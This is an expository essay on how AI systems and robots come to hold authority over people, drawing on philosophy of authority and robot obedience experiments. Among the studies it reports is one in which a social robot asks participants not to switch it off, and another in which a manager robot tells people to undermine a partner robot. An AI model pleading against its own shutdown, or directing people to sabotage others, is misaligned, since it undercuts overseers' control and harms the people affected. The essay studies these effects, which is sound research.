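# How AI Systems Could Gain Authority over People as They Take On Roles with Decision-Making Power

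## What authority means, and how a machine could come to have it

Authority is a relation between unequal parties in which one gives directions or makes claims and the other goes along because of who or what the source is. For most of history the source has been another person, such as a doctor, a teacher or an employer. Software and robots now do some of the work of those positions. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) lists tutor, life coach, moral adviser and romantic partner among the roles in which people already use chatbots. Employers use other systems to recruit staff and assign work. A system's perceived authority is the degree to which people regard it as entitled to direct them or as knowing better than they do, whether or not that view is correct.

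### One instruction from three machines

Suppose an elderly woman who lives alone is told, "Take this tablet now." The instruction might come from a reminder app on her phone, from a robot that clinic staff have introduced to her as a nurse, or from a system that also decides who receives home care and for how many hours a week. She may take the tablet in every case, but for different reasons.

The app holds no position. If she obeys it, it is probably because its reminders have been right before, or because she assumes software keeps track of doses better than she can. This is informal authority, which no one assigns. It arises because users believe a system is more capable than they are. Earp and colleagues note that human groups have it too, when a "natural leader" emerges.

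The robot has formal authority, which comes with an assigned role such as teacher, experimenter or manager. The clinic gave the robot this authority by calling it a "nurse", so the robot has it on the first day, before the woman knows how good its advice is.

An AI care system that decides whether a woman keeps her Tuesday visits has outcome control, the power to give or withhold things people want, such as pay, grades or access. If the system tells her to take a tablet, she might think it is wrong but take the tablet anyway to keep her visits.

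In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) varied both a robot's role and its control over money, and they call outcome control "real authority". Many theorists would not call it authority at all. In *Computer says no*, Weggemans (2025) distinguishes authority from both persuasion and force. A mother with authority over her son can get him to do a chore without arguing or making threats. If she has to do either, her authority has lapsed for the moment. Argument and force still matter in the background, because the son assumes she could give reasons and knows she could punish him. On this view, the care system has authority only while people comply without anyone needing to mention the hours. Using the separate term "outcome control" leaves that dispute open and lets researchers measure the effect of rewards and penalties separately from the effect of a title.

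### Reasons to believe and reasons to act

Philosophers distinguish between epistemic and practical authority. A source has epistemic authority when people take its word as a reason to believe something, and practical authority when people take its directives as a reason to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives a doctor's diagnosis as an example of a reason to believe, and contrasts it with a directive, which is a reason to act. The instruction "Take this tablet now" carries both a claim that a dose is due and an order to take it. An older phrasing, which Weggemans also uses, distinguishes being "an authority" on a subject from being "in authority" over people.

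Authority can exist without any power to command. Weggemans recounts that in republican Rome, magistrates could issue enforceable commands while the Senate could only advise, but the popular assembly usually did what the Senate urged. The historian Theodor Mommsen described the Senate's word as more than advice and less than command. The same could fairly be said of a phone app's recommendations once a patient has stopped second-guessing them.

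*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority. The source must be in a substantially better position than the person in some domain, and it must be able and prepared to help her reach her goals there, such as forming true beliefs. She must also correctly believe that the source meets these conditions. The standard is relative, so the app could be an authority on dosage for the patient but not for her pharmacist. Some philosophers also require an authority to hold beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which would rule out many machines. Lange argues that this requirement must be wrong because AI systems plainly serve as epistemic authorities already. That argument seems too quick, because people's readiness to treat a system as an authority is evidence that they perceive it as one, and people can perceive a charlatan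 that way too.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts generative AI with calculators, maps and clocks, which people trust from experience without usually treating them as epistemic authorities. Many people do treat chatbots as epistemic authorities, for tasks such as summarising medical consultations and assessing job applications.

The most influential account of practical authority is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's. It starts from the observation that a directive is a reason to act independently of its content. If the nurse's instruction to take the tablet now is a reason to take it now, an instruction to wait until four would have been a reason to wait. Raz adds that a directive combines a reason to do the act with a reason not to act on certain competing considerations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so those considerations are excluded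 rather than weighed against it. A manager's order excludes the employee's thought that another task would be more efficient, but not the thought that the task is dangerous. Likewise, the nurse's instruction excludes "I don't feel like it" but not "I am allergic to this."

### Legitimate authority and sensible deference

Surrendering one's judgement like this looks irrational, or even wrong, but Raz argues that it can serve the person who does it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out two conditions. Under the normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate if people better conform to the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working from those reasons directly. Under the independence condition, getting the matter right must also be more important than deciding for oneself. Raz also holds that directives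 should rest on reasons that already apply to the person. The patient already has reason to stay well and avoid a double dose, so an app that tracks doses better than she does could meet these conditions. If the app's maker had tuned the reminders to sell more tablets, they would not rest on her reasons. She may also be entitled to decide for herself whether to continue a treatment that makes her miserable, even if the app would choose better.

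Raz's account has a well-known difficulty, which matters more for machines than for states. Superior advice is sensible to follow, but it doesn't obviously oblige anyone to obey. The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose client would do better by following all her instructions. She seems to pass Raz's test, but she has no standing to demand compliance, and the client owes her no explanation for ignoring her. Raz replied that a duty to follow directives need not give anyone a right to demand obedience. If anything, Darwall's intuition is stronger when the adviser is a chatbot.

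Raz's view requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani doubts that they often can. People such as a patient with a new app may be unable to tell whether following directives improves their conduct, and there may be no common scale for weighing that improvement against the value of deciding for themselves.

Social scientists generally use "legitimacy" differently, to mean people's acceptance that a party's power over them is proper and fairly held. Experiments can measure this acceptance but can't settle whether a system passes Raz's test. A system may pass the test without being accepted, or the reverse.

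Discussions of AI often blur compliance, deference, trust and reliance. Compliance is doing what one is told, with or without agreeing. Deference is replacing one's own judgement with another's. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, also distinguish trust, the expectation that a system is competent and dependable, from reliance, which is what people do with its output. An employee may have to follow a system she distrusts, or may trust its advice and still deny its right to decide. In their example, an AI system recommends how to allocate work and a human manager decides. The firm then turns the recommendations into default assignments and requires staff to justify every override. The software's authority has grown, though it is no more capable than before. Anyone who counted only how often staff followed the recommendations would see compliance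 rise and could easily mistake it for trust.

When is deference sensible? The case for going all the way rests on track records. If a source is right more often than its user, any weight she gives to her own view will tend to lower her accuracy. Lange rejects this for AI systems, partly because users may assume that a successful system has already considered whatever they know, and partly because these systems show few of the signs, such as hesitation, by which people catch a human expert's mistakes. He proposes that users treat the output as one weighty reason among their own. By default they defer, but they hold back or reconsider in any of four situations:

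- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The patient who remembers taking a tablet an hour ago and forgetting to log it falls under the last of these, and should not take another. In other cases the rule is difficult to follow, because she would need to know where the system has been reliable and where it has failed. She may be able to learn this about a dosage app, but it is much harder with a chatbot that answers questions on every subject.

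### Where a machine's power could come from

In their 1959 chapter *The Bases of Social Power*, the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven sorted one person's power over another into five bases. They defined each base by what the person subject to the power perceives, so the scheme also applies to machines without assuming anything about what goes on inside them.

| Base of power | What the person perceives | What an AI system can have or appear to have |
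|---|---|---|
| Reward | The other party can provide something she wants | Control over pay, grades, shifts or hours of care |
| Coercion | The other party can penalise her | The means to suspend an account, lower a rating or refuse a claim |
| Legitimacy | The other party has a right to direct her | A role that an institution has assigned, such as nurse or manager |
| Identification | She feels close to the other party or wants to be like it | A familiar voice, a shared history of conversations, apparent affection |
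| Expertise | The other party knows more than she does | Accurate answers, or only fluent and confident ones |

Reward and coercion last only if they are connected to something real, such as a payroll or a care budget. The other bases can rest on appearances for a long time. Weggemans cites experiments from 1974 in which Leonard Bickman had a research assistant give instructions to passers-by, who complied far more often when he wore a police-style uniform than when he dressed casually or as a milkman. A job title may have a similar effect for a machine. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that calling the same technology an "assistant", "adviser" or "manager" can change its status.

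They also insist that people set all of this up, and that responsibility stays with the organisation that chose the title, connected the system to the payroll and wrote the rule about overrides.

### How the idea developed

Stanley Milgram contributed the most to research on obedience to authority. His paper *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) reported on forty men who had answered an advertisement for a study of memory at Yale. An experimenter in a lab coat told each man to test a "learner" in another room on pairs of words and to give him an electric shock after every mistake, increasing the voltage in steps from 15 to 450. The learner was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks. When a participant balked, the experimenter worked through four scripted prompts, the last of which told the participant he had no other choice. Twenty-six of the forty continued to 450 volts.

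The experimenter had almost no outcome control, since the men had already been paid and knew they could keep the money whatever happened. He did have a role, a setting and an air of knowing what he was doing. His presence also mattered, since only about a fifth of participants continued to the end in a later variation where he gave his orders by telephone. A phone app seems closer to that condition than to an experimenter in the room. Other researchers have since put robots in the experimenter's place.

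A second line of work, known as "computers are social actors", began in the 1990s with Clifford Nass. In Yasseri and colleagues' summary, people applied norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers while fully aware that they were machines. One experiment found that working interdependently with a computer could affect how open people were to its influence. Knowing that something is a machine therefore doesn't prevent people from responding to it socially. This falls well short of showing that they would obey it, since most people are polite to many others whose orders they would not follow.

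The phrase "algorithmic authority" spread through a 2009 blog post by Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet. He meant the decision to treat "an unmanaged process of extracting value from diverse, untrustworthy sources" as authoritative, without any person vouching for the result. His examples, excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority*, include Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages, and Wikipedia's practice of reviewing articles after publication. Shirky thought of authority as a social agreement, in a line quoted in *Authority* (Gregorio, 2009). According to *Legal and Algorithmic Authority*, he held that an authoritative source is one that a person and the rest of her reference group trust together.

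Shirky discussed only epistemic authority. A search engine ranks pages and leaves the user to decide what to do. A chatbot can also tell the user what to do and answer objections, and an institution can give the same software a job title or a budget. Weggemans therefore uses a broader term, "digital authority", for a technology's capacity to produce output that people accept out of trust and respect, or act as if they did.

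### The claim to test

Together, these ideas suggest a testable hypothesis that assigned roles, apparent competence, closeness and control over outcomes each add to a system's perceived authority. These four factors correspond to French and Raven's bases of power, with reward and coercion combined under control over outcomes. None of the four effects can be assumed. In Saunderson and Nejat's study, for example, the robot was less persuasive in an authority role than as a peer.

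Authority gained in one role may also help a system obtain the next, though this part of the claim is harder to test. For example, a patient stops checking her dosage app after a year of correct reminders. Her clinic, pleased with the results, puts the same software into a robot and calls it a nurse. The council that pays for home care then notices that the robot already collects information on how its patients are doing, and asks for a score to help set their hours of care. Each step looks reasonable to the people who take it, but a year of correct reminders is very little evidence that the software can judge who needs a carer.

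## Experiments in which a robot gives the orders

Milgram's experimenter had almost no outcome control, so putting a machine in his place tests how far people will obey it because of its role alone. *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) describes such an experiment at the University of Manitoba in Canada, which used a tedious task instead of electric shocks.

### Renaming files for 80 minutes

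Participants thought they were producing examples for a machine-learning system. Each of them changed image file extensions from .jpg to .png by hand. The first batch had ten files, and later ones had 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, though nobody told participants how many there would be. The researchers asked people for as much data as they could give, and told them twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave whenever they felt they had given enough. Two members of the team, James Young and Derek Cormier, describe the set-up in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014).

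Half the participants had a human experimenter, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and the other half had a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. Both were called Jim. The researchers said they were helping the engineering department test the robot's artificial intelligence, but an operator in the next room controlled its speech and gestures, using a mixture of prepared and improvised replies. Evan Ackerman quotes the paper's account of this in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. The researchers also warned participants that the robot needed "thinking time", which gave the operator time to react while a light blinked on its chest.

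When a participant tried to stop, Jim gave the first of four prods, and moved to the next one each time the participant insisted:

1. a request to carry on, because the researchers needed more data;
2. a reminder that they still didn't have enough;
3. "It's essential that you continue";
4. a statement that the experiment depended on it.

If a participant gave in and went back to the files, Jim started again with the first prod the next time she tried to quit. The session ended early if she objected five times in a row, the last time after the fourth prod. Otherwise it ended at 80 minutes, and the researchers counted everyone who lasted that long as obedient.

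Under this generous definition of obedience, someone could complain twenty times and still count as obedient if she resumed work after each complaint. But the prods are milder than Milgram's, the last of which told people they had no choice.

When the human Jim gave the orders, 86% of participants stayed to the end, compared with 46% when the robot did. People argued with the robot, offered compromises and tried to reason with it, and many then carried on renaming files. Some said afterwards they thought it might be broken. According to Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It*, participants also complained more crudely to the robot than to the actor, sometimes swearing at it. Yet 76% regarded the robot as a legitimate authority, though they found it hard to say why. Many people must therefore have accepted the robot's authority but stopped before the end, which is a reason to measure legitimacy and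 compliance separately.

The 40-point gap between the human Jim and the robot Jim is hard to interpret because they differed in several ways. The actor was a full-sized adult in a lab coat, and his answers were more varied than the robot's. The robot was knee-high and had a child's voice, and participants might also have been less willing to obey a human of that size with that voice. Some participants also realised that a person was controlling the robot.

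*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared the Nao with machines that look nothing like a person, including a disc-shaped Roomba robot vacuum and a machine resembling a computer server with lights and sounds. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison between a human and a humanoid robot.

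| Who gave the orders | Participants who obeyed |
|---|---|
| Manitoba, actor in a lab coat | 86% |
| Manitoba, Nao humanoid | 46% |
| Manitoba, disc-shaped robot | 38% |
| Manitoba, computer server | 50% |
| 2025 replication, human | 75% |
| 2025 replication, humanoid robot | 63% |

A box with lights got people to obey about as well as a humanoid did. The follow-up involved only 32 people, so one or two of them account for the difference between the disc and the server. Geiskkovitch and her colleagues report only that they failed to find an effect of the robot's body or its apparent autonomy, which doesn't show that there is none. They suggest that obedience may depend more on whether people perceive the machine as having authority. If so, obedience comes mostly from the role the machine is assigned, and an institution could give that role to almost any device that talks.

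The gap in the 2025 replication is only 12 points. People may have become more used to taking instructions from machines since 2013, but the two experiments also used different samples, and the percentages alone aren't enough to separate these explanations. Maj and colleagues also found that people worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot, which the share of people who kept going doesn't measure. A robot supervisor could keep most of its staff working and still get less out of them than a human would.

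How long people keep obeying may be a more sensitive measure than how many obey. In an experiment at the US Air Force Academy, 72 cadets practised finding tanks in blurry radar images with a coach, who was a human, a Nao or a modified Roomba. The computer kept showing them made-up passing scores, but when they tried to move on to the test, the coach prompted them to keep practising. They continued for an average of 27.6 minutes with the human, 9.7 with the Nao and 11.4 with the Roomba. Part of this difference probably comes from the setting, because the human coach was the experimenter and stayed with the cadets, whereas the robots worked alone with them. Most of the participants were also first-year cadets, who train to follow orders from people.

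### A robot in Milgram's laboratory

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had participants press the buttons of a fake electric shock generator in ascending order, as in Milgram's study. Twenty people took instructions from a professor and twenty from a humanoid robot. The researchers had excluded volunteers who might recognise the experiment.

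Eighteen of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten buttons. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that the two who defied the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at button 8. Maj told the outlet that the team knew of no earlier study that had shown people willing to harm another human on a robot's orders.

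Ten buttons reach only 150 volts, a third of the way up Milgram's scale. Researchers may now repeat his procedure only up to that level, and must look after participants' mental state afterwards. The cut-off also has some scientific basis. In a later version of Milgram's experiment, the learner first demanded to be let out at 150 volts, and most people who went past that point continued to 450. Pressing the tenth button on a professor's orders is therefore a fair indication that someone would press the thirtieth. It's less clear that this holds when a robot gives the orders, since the experiment ended before the robot could tell anyone to continue to higher voltages.

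With only 40 participants, the experiment was too small to establish Grzyb and colleagues' conclusion that it made no difference whether a professor or a robot gave the instructions. When 18 people out of 20 obey, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, so a real gap of 12 points, like the one in the file-renaming replication, would be easy to miss. Obedience in both groups was also close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear.

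These figures are weak evidence that people defer to robots more readily about hurting a stranger than about renaming files, because the tasks also differ in other ways. In Manitoba, the researchers had stressed that participants could stop, and 80 minutes of renaming files gave them plenty of time to reconsider. The shock procedure is short, and each step is only slightly more severe than the last.

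Physical presence seems to matter in both kinds of task. Dolinski later tested 40 people in each of four versions of the shock procedure and found that obedience rose when the experimenter was physically present and fell when the learner was. Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) found that people were more likely to follow an odd instruction, such as throwing a book in the bin, from a robot in front of them than from one on video.

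A person giving orders may lose much of their advantage over a machine when both appear on a screen. Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) had either an animated character or a person on video chat tell participants to carry out up to 18 embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% of participants completed all the tasks in each condition. This setup is closer to using a chatbot than the experiments with Nao robots are, though the tasks harmed no one.

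### A guard, a professor and a manager

The people in these experiments had all signed up for a study. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney wanted to test people who hadn't, so on two Sunday afternoons they placed a PR2, a large robot with two arms, in front of a main exit of a public building and waited for people to leave.

The robot said the exit was closed and told people to use another one 30 metres away. If someone kept coming, it raised its torso and spread its arms, but still left enough room to get past. It made these movements faster if the person was walking faster. Twenty-nine of 48 people (60%) took the other exit. In a milder version, the robot kept its arms still and held a sign saying the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78%) complied.

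The difference between the two versions could be due to chance, but like Saunderson and Nejat's result, it doesn't support the idea that people are more likely to obey a more forceful robot. The Sydney researchers suspected that people had complied more out of trust in the robot than out of submission to it. A 30-metre detour is also a very small request. The experiment didn't compare the robot with a human guard or with a sign alone, and a sign might have turned away just as many people.

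Aroyo and colleagues (2018) asked participants to assess how well a highly realistic android could teach. The android was made in the likeness of Hiroshi Ishiguro, a well-known Japanese professor. It made 14 requests, each harder to justify morally than the one before, and repeated a request more insistently if the participant didn't respond. Participants accepted the android's authority and complied even with requests they considered immoral. Ishiguro's reputation may have influenced participants who knew of him, so it is difficult to say how much authority the android would have had without his likeness.

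In *I Know That Other Robot, You Can Turn Them Off* (Wright, Dang and Sebo, 2025), a manager robot directed each of fifty participants and a partner robot as they built a series of towers together. During the task, the manager told the participant to undermine the partner's work. In one version of the experiment, the two robots had a shared history and favored each other, while in the other they had no history and treated each other neutrally.

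Participants were significantly less likely to carry out the undermining instructions when the robots had a shared history, even though they then viewed both the manager and its partner more positively. Perhaps they had come to see the partner as someone's friend and didn't want to undermine it. Dolinski also found that people obeyed less when the learner was in the room and so harder to ignore. A machine's authority in a group seems to depend partly on whom its orders would hurt.

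### A supervisor that makes mistakes

In most of these experiments, participants could tell that an instruction was unpleasant or tedious but had no way of knowing if it was wrong. *What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023) used errors that anyone could check. Participants followed recipes at a make-believe stove while a UR5, a faceless mechanical arm, handed them the ingredients. As a supervisor, the arm talked them through each step and chose the next ingredient. As a subordinate, it said it was still learning and waited for the participant to ask for each item.

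Participants rated the supervisor arm at 4.4 on average and the subordinate arm at 1.5, on a scale from 1 (subordinate) to 6 (supervisor). A different script and a more active part in the task were enough to make participants see a factory robot arm as more of a supervisor.

Each participant cooked two recipes, and in each one the arm handed over a wrong ingredient, either a mushroom instead of sausage or a courgette instead of spinach. People cooked with the wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials with the supervisor and in none of 35 with the subordinate. In four of the nine cases the participant hadn't noticed the mistake, which resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In the other five the participant pointed out the mistake, in one case by asking "what if it is wrong", but then used the ingredient anyway, complying without deferring because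 they still thought the robot was wrong.

Greater trust doesn't obviously explain this. After the first recipe, participants rated their trust in the supervisor at an average of 63 out of 100 and in the subordinate at 58, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Yet eight of the nine mistaken uses happened during that recipe. In the second recipe, the arm said "Oops. I think I made a mistake" three seconds after the error, and only one participant, who hadn't noticed the problem, used the wrong item.

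The comparison between supervisor and subordinate isn't entirely fair. Participants working with the subordinate had just asked for sausage by name, so a mushroom was an obvious mismatch, whereas those working with the supervisor had made no such request. Karli and colleagues also point out that they introduced the supervisor as an expert, and that people unfamiliar with robots may have assumed it was always right. They excluded five of the 20 people assigned to the supervisor because those five hadn't perceived it as one. Even if all five had rejected the wrong ingredient both times, the supervisor's figure would still have been 9 in 40, compared with zero for the subordinate. The exclusions alone therefore don't explain the gap, though a larger experiment could well find a smaller one.

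### Whom were the participants obeying?

A sceptic could argue that participants were obeying the researcher who had put the robot there, not the robot. Some participants in Manitoba cited trust in the robot's programmers or an obligation to the lead researcher. Vice reports that several seemed uneasy or guilty when the robot told them it was letting the lead researcher know that the session had ended. One apologised and said, "I didn't want to stop the research." Cormier and colleagues noted that people may shift the authority role from the robot to a person.

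Another version of the objection is that participants obeyed the robot to serve science, which the researcher represented. Birney (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, builds on the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam's argument that Milgram's participants were willing to do harm because they identified with the science. Young (2024), in *Participants go further for 'hard' science studies*, summarises research in which people were more willing to follow harmful instructions from teams they saw as doing "hard" science. Critics reply that this willingness doesn't match accounts of how Milgram's participants behaved. But the idea fits the Manitoba experiment rather well, since all four prods appeal to the needs of the research and none to Jim's rank.

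Obedience to the researcher may explain why people cooperate with a laboratory robot at all, but not why they follow one robot and ignore another. Karli and colleagues ran both versions of their cooking task and changed only the robot's script and its part in the work. If participants had simply been obeying the experimenter, they should have used the mushroom about as often in either version. Likewise, the same research team was behind the manager robot in both of Wright and colleagues' groups, yet obedience varied with how the two robots treated each other.

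A harder test is to have the robot contradict the researcher. In an experiment with 106 people, the experimenter told participants to switch off a social robot after working with it, and the robot later asked them not to. A third left it on. They can't have been following the experimenter's instruction, although some may have guessed that the robot's request was part of the experiment. Participants with more positive attitudes to robots were more likely to leave it on, and the robot's request was closer to a plea than an order. Since two thirds still switched it off, the result is better evidence that a robot can lead some people to disregard a human's instruction than that it can have more authority than the human.

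The field experiment in Sydney removes the researcher's influence more completely, because the people leaving the building had received no briefing. It still leaves the institution's influence in place, since a robot blocking a door in a public building looks as though the management put it there, and most people would assume somebody had a reason for closing the exit.

Laboratory studies have other limits that changing the script wouldn't fix. Volunteers have good reason to think that a university wouldn't let them electrocute a stranger, and psychologists have long questioned how realistic the shock procedure seems to participants. Sessions are short and the robots are a novelty, so people have little time to learn what a particular machine gets wrong. The robots could also do little. The Manitoba robot's replies came from a hidden human, and the robot in the Milgram study followed a fixed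 pattern. A robot that ran on a language model could answer objections in its own words for as long as someone kept arguing. That might wear people down or give them more to disagree with, and neither experiment can show which.

The sceptic's objection is much less reassuring about deployed systems than it sounds. A warehouse robot has an employer behind it and a robot nurse has a clinic, so if authority passes from an institution to its machine in a laboratory, it should pass to these machines too. Employers usually have outcome control as well, whereas the Manitoba researchers had told people they were free to go, so workers should be more compliant than volunteers. But workers also have months to discover the machine's faults, and colleagues who already know them, which may make them less compliant.

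A robot whose authority comes from an institution can also keep that authority when it works badly. People who obey a robot because a clinic uses it may follow instructions that nobody at the clinic has approved, since they can't easily tell which ones those are. Some of the Manitoba participants suspected that the robot was broken but kept renaming files. They may have assumed that a researcher would step in if something was really wrong, which was reasonable because a member of the team was controlling the robot from the next room. A clinic that has bought a robot to save staff time may have nobody monitoring it, but its patients would hear the same instructions as if someone were.

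## When people accept a machine in charge, and when they resist

Putting a robot in charge does not consistently make people more likely to follow it. Participants who cooked with a robot arm acting as supervisor sometimes used ingredients they knew were wrong. Saunderson and Nejat's participants, however, took less notice of a robot in charge than of a robot helper. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), which reviews earlier work on compliance with robots, calls the findings on authority mixed. In one experiment it cites, people complied more with a robot they thought had more authority than the experimenter. In another, participants worked with a human and a robot and were influenced more by whichever had authority.

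Some of this disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. In the Manitoba and Milgram-type experiments, a robot and a person had the same role, so the results can show how a robot leader compares with a human one, but not how much difference the role makes. Saunderson and Nejat kept the robot the same and changed its role. Karli and colleagues did the same with their kitchen arm but got the opposite result.

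### A robot experimenter and a robot helper

Saunderson and Nejat recruited 32 people aged 18 to 41 to do memory tasks and puzzles with Pepper, a humanoid robot. For half of them, Pepper was the experimenter. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes how these participants knocked on the door, heard the robot invite them in, and found no person in the room. Saunderson, watching through a camera, saw most of them look uncomfortable for 30 seconds to two minutes. The other half met Saunderson, who ran the session himself and told them Pepper was there to help.

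The tasks were hard enough to make people want a second opinion. Participants gave an answer, Pepper suggested one, and they then gave a final answer. The researchers measured Pepper's influence by comparing each participant's first and final answers.

| Pepper's role | Persuasiveness with men | Persuasiveness with women |
|---|---|---|
| Peer | about 60% | about 60% |
| Authority | about 25% | about 45% |

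If the authority group had as many men as women, its average was about 35%, 25 points below the peer group's. The percentages probably measure how far answers moved rather than how many people changed them, because Popular Science also reports that most people in the authority group had changed answers to fit Pepper's hints by the end. With 16 people in each group, the difference between men and women is based on very few participants.

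Everyone finished the study, so the people in the authority group did accept Pepper's direction of the session. They worked through the tasks it set but gave less weight to its answers. The role seems to have given Pepper practical authority over the session but not much epistemic authority about the puzzles. The Manitoba robot never asked anyone to change their mind about a fact, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

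The design also allows other explanations. A human experimenter vouched for the peer robot, while the robot in charge had to vouch for itself. If machines get their authority from the people and institutions behind them, the "peer" may have had more authority than the robot in charge. Participants may also have suspected a trick when an experimenter offered answers to its own test. A human experimenter might have aroused the same suspicion, but the study had no group with a human in that role. Saunderson and Nejat therefore rely on other people's research when they say the result is contrary to what happens between humans.

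### Why penalties worked less well than rewards

Pepper also controlled some of the participants' money. According to the University of Toronto, each person did a set of three tasks twice, first with Pepper offering money for correct answers and then with Pepper fining them for wrong ones. The robot was more persuasive when it offered rewards.

Saunderson and Nejat explain this with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. People tend to choose the safer option when they stand to gain and to gamble when they stand to lose. Participants followed Pepper more when they could win money, presumably because its suggestions seemed safer than their own estimates. When they faced a loss, they were more willing to gamble on their own estimates. This explanation implies that people thought Pepper's answers were fairly reliable, even though they resisted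 it as an authority.

The order of the rounds offers a simpler explanation. If everyone did the reward round first, then by the penalty round they had more practice, more time to notice any poor suggestions, and perhaps more confidence in their own answers.

The experiment is a limited test of outcome control too. Pepper's payments depended on whether an answer was right, so participants could ignore the robot without losing anything if their own answer was correct. A manager who cuts the hours of anyone who disobeys has much more direct control over people and might get more compliance, at least while the staff need the work. People may still object to a machine having that power. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* summarises an experiment by Jois and Wagner, which found that people complied less with punishments that a robot administered and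 might not accept its authority to punish.

### Three explanations for the resistance

Saunderson and Nejat suggest that participants may not have accepted Pepper as a legitimate authority, may have found its behaviour dominant, or may have felt that it threatened their autonomy.

Saunderson told Popular Science that legitimacy depends on a sense of shared identity and on trust that the authority can achieve a common goal. A student accepts a teacher's direction because both want the student to learn and the student thinks the teacher can bring that about. The participants had no history with Pepper, and many had probably never met a social robot. If this explanation is right, the robot should have more influence when there is a good reason for it to be in charge, even if it gives the same instructions.

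Dominance has more to do with manner. Participants called the authoritative Pepper "inhuman" and "creepy", according to Cosmos. *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024), a study with 335 participants, found that people were less accepting of a robot that used a command or went first when they had not expected it to. But a polite manner isn't always best. Goetz and colleagues found that compliance rose when a robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task, so a cheerful robot guard might do worse than a stern one. If dominance is the problem, a robot could keep its role and get better results by changing how it speaks.

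If people resist the robot because it threatens their autonomy, neither a better justification nor a softer voice should help much while it is still telling them what to do. Saunderson points to the low figure for men, and to a review of 70 studies which found that men tend to defy authority figures more than women do. He rightly calls this speculative, given how few men were in the study.

All three explanations fit the Toronto result, because the experiment changed only the robot's role. To tell them apart, researchers would have to keep the robot in command and vary whether it had a good claim to that position.

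### Giving the robot a right to lead

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, did this in two of their three preregistered experiments, for which they recorded their plans before collecting data. The experiments took place online with a virtual robot, and the 431 participants in total had to decide how to allocate resources when the best split was uncertain. Whoever held power had the leader's role, made the final decision and distributed a bonus, and so had both formal authority and outcome control.

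The researchers varied whether the robot or a human held this power, and whether they gave participants reasons to think the arrangement legitimate, reasons to think it illegitimate, or no explanation. The reasons concerned competence and fair procedure. For instance, a leader might deserve the position because it is better at the task or because the process that chose it treated everyone fairly.

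Participants complied more with a robot whose power was legitimate than with one whose power was not. The robot was in charge either way, so being in charge can't by itself explain the difference. Legitimacy could also explain why earlier studies disagreed. In Karli and colleagues' study, the supervising robot arm had the recipe and was introduced as an expert, which gave it some claim to direct the cooking. Participants in the Pepper study had no comparable reason to think the robot should be running an experiment. But this comparison was made after the results were known, and the cooking and puzzle studies differed in many other ways.

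Competence is hard to use as a test of legitimacy because it gives people two reasons to comply. A participant may think the better allocator ought to lead, or she may expect to earn more from its allocation. Only the first reason involves accepting its power, while the second is closer to taking advice from Darwall's financial adviser, who has no right to command. Fair procedure is a better test because a leader can win its position fairly and still be poor at the task. If a fair procedure raises compliance by itself, people are less likely to be complying because they expect better results.

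The effect may also be larger outside the experiment. Cao and colleagues consider their manipulation of legitimacy relatively weak, which may be why some of the participants' attitudes changed less than their compliance did. On the other hand, participants made their decisions on a continuous scale, so they could easily move part of the way towards the leader's view, whereas a worker who has to obey or refuse an order cannot compromise in this way.

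### What the third experiment measured

In the third experiment, Cao and colleagues let participants form their own view of the leader's legitimacy during a more realistic collaboration. People saw the robot leader as less legitimate than the human leader and complied with it less. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in compliance the difference in perceived legitimacy explained.

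The calculation is simple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants rate a human leader's legitimacy at 5 out of 7 and a robot leader's at 4. Having a robot leader therefore changes legitimacy by −1. Suppose also that, among people with the same kind of leader, each extra point of legitimacy goes with 6 more percentage points of compliance. The indirect effect of having a robot leader is the product of the two:

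−1 × 6 = −6 percentage points

If compliance with the robot is 8 points lower in total, 6 of those points are the indirect effect, which comes through legitimacy. The other 2 are the direct effect, which covers everything the analysis left out, such as dislike of the robot's voice. The indirect effect would be zero if people rated the two leaders as equally legitimate, or if legitimacy had no effect on whether they complied.

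The weak point of such an analysis is usually the second step, because researchers can randomly assign people to a human or a robot leader, but they can't randomly assign how legitimate each person finds that leader. Someone who likes gadgets might rate the robot as more legitimate and also follow it more, without either causing the other. Someone who has followed the robot might decide afterwards that it deserved to lead, since that is more comfortable than admitting they had no good reason to follow it.

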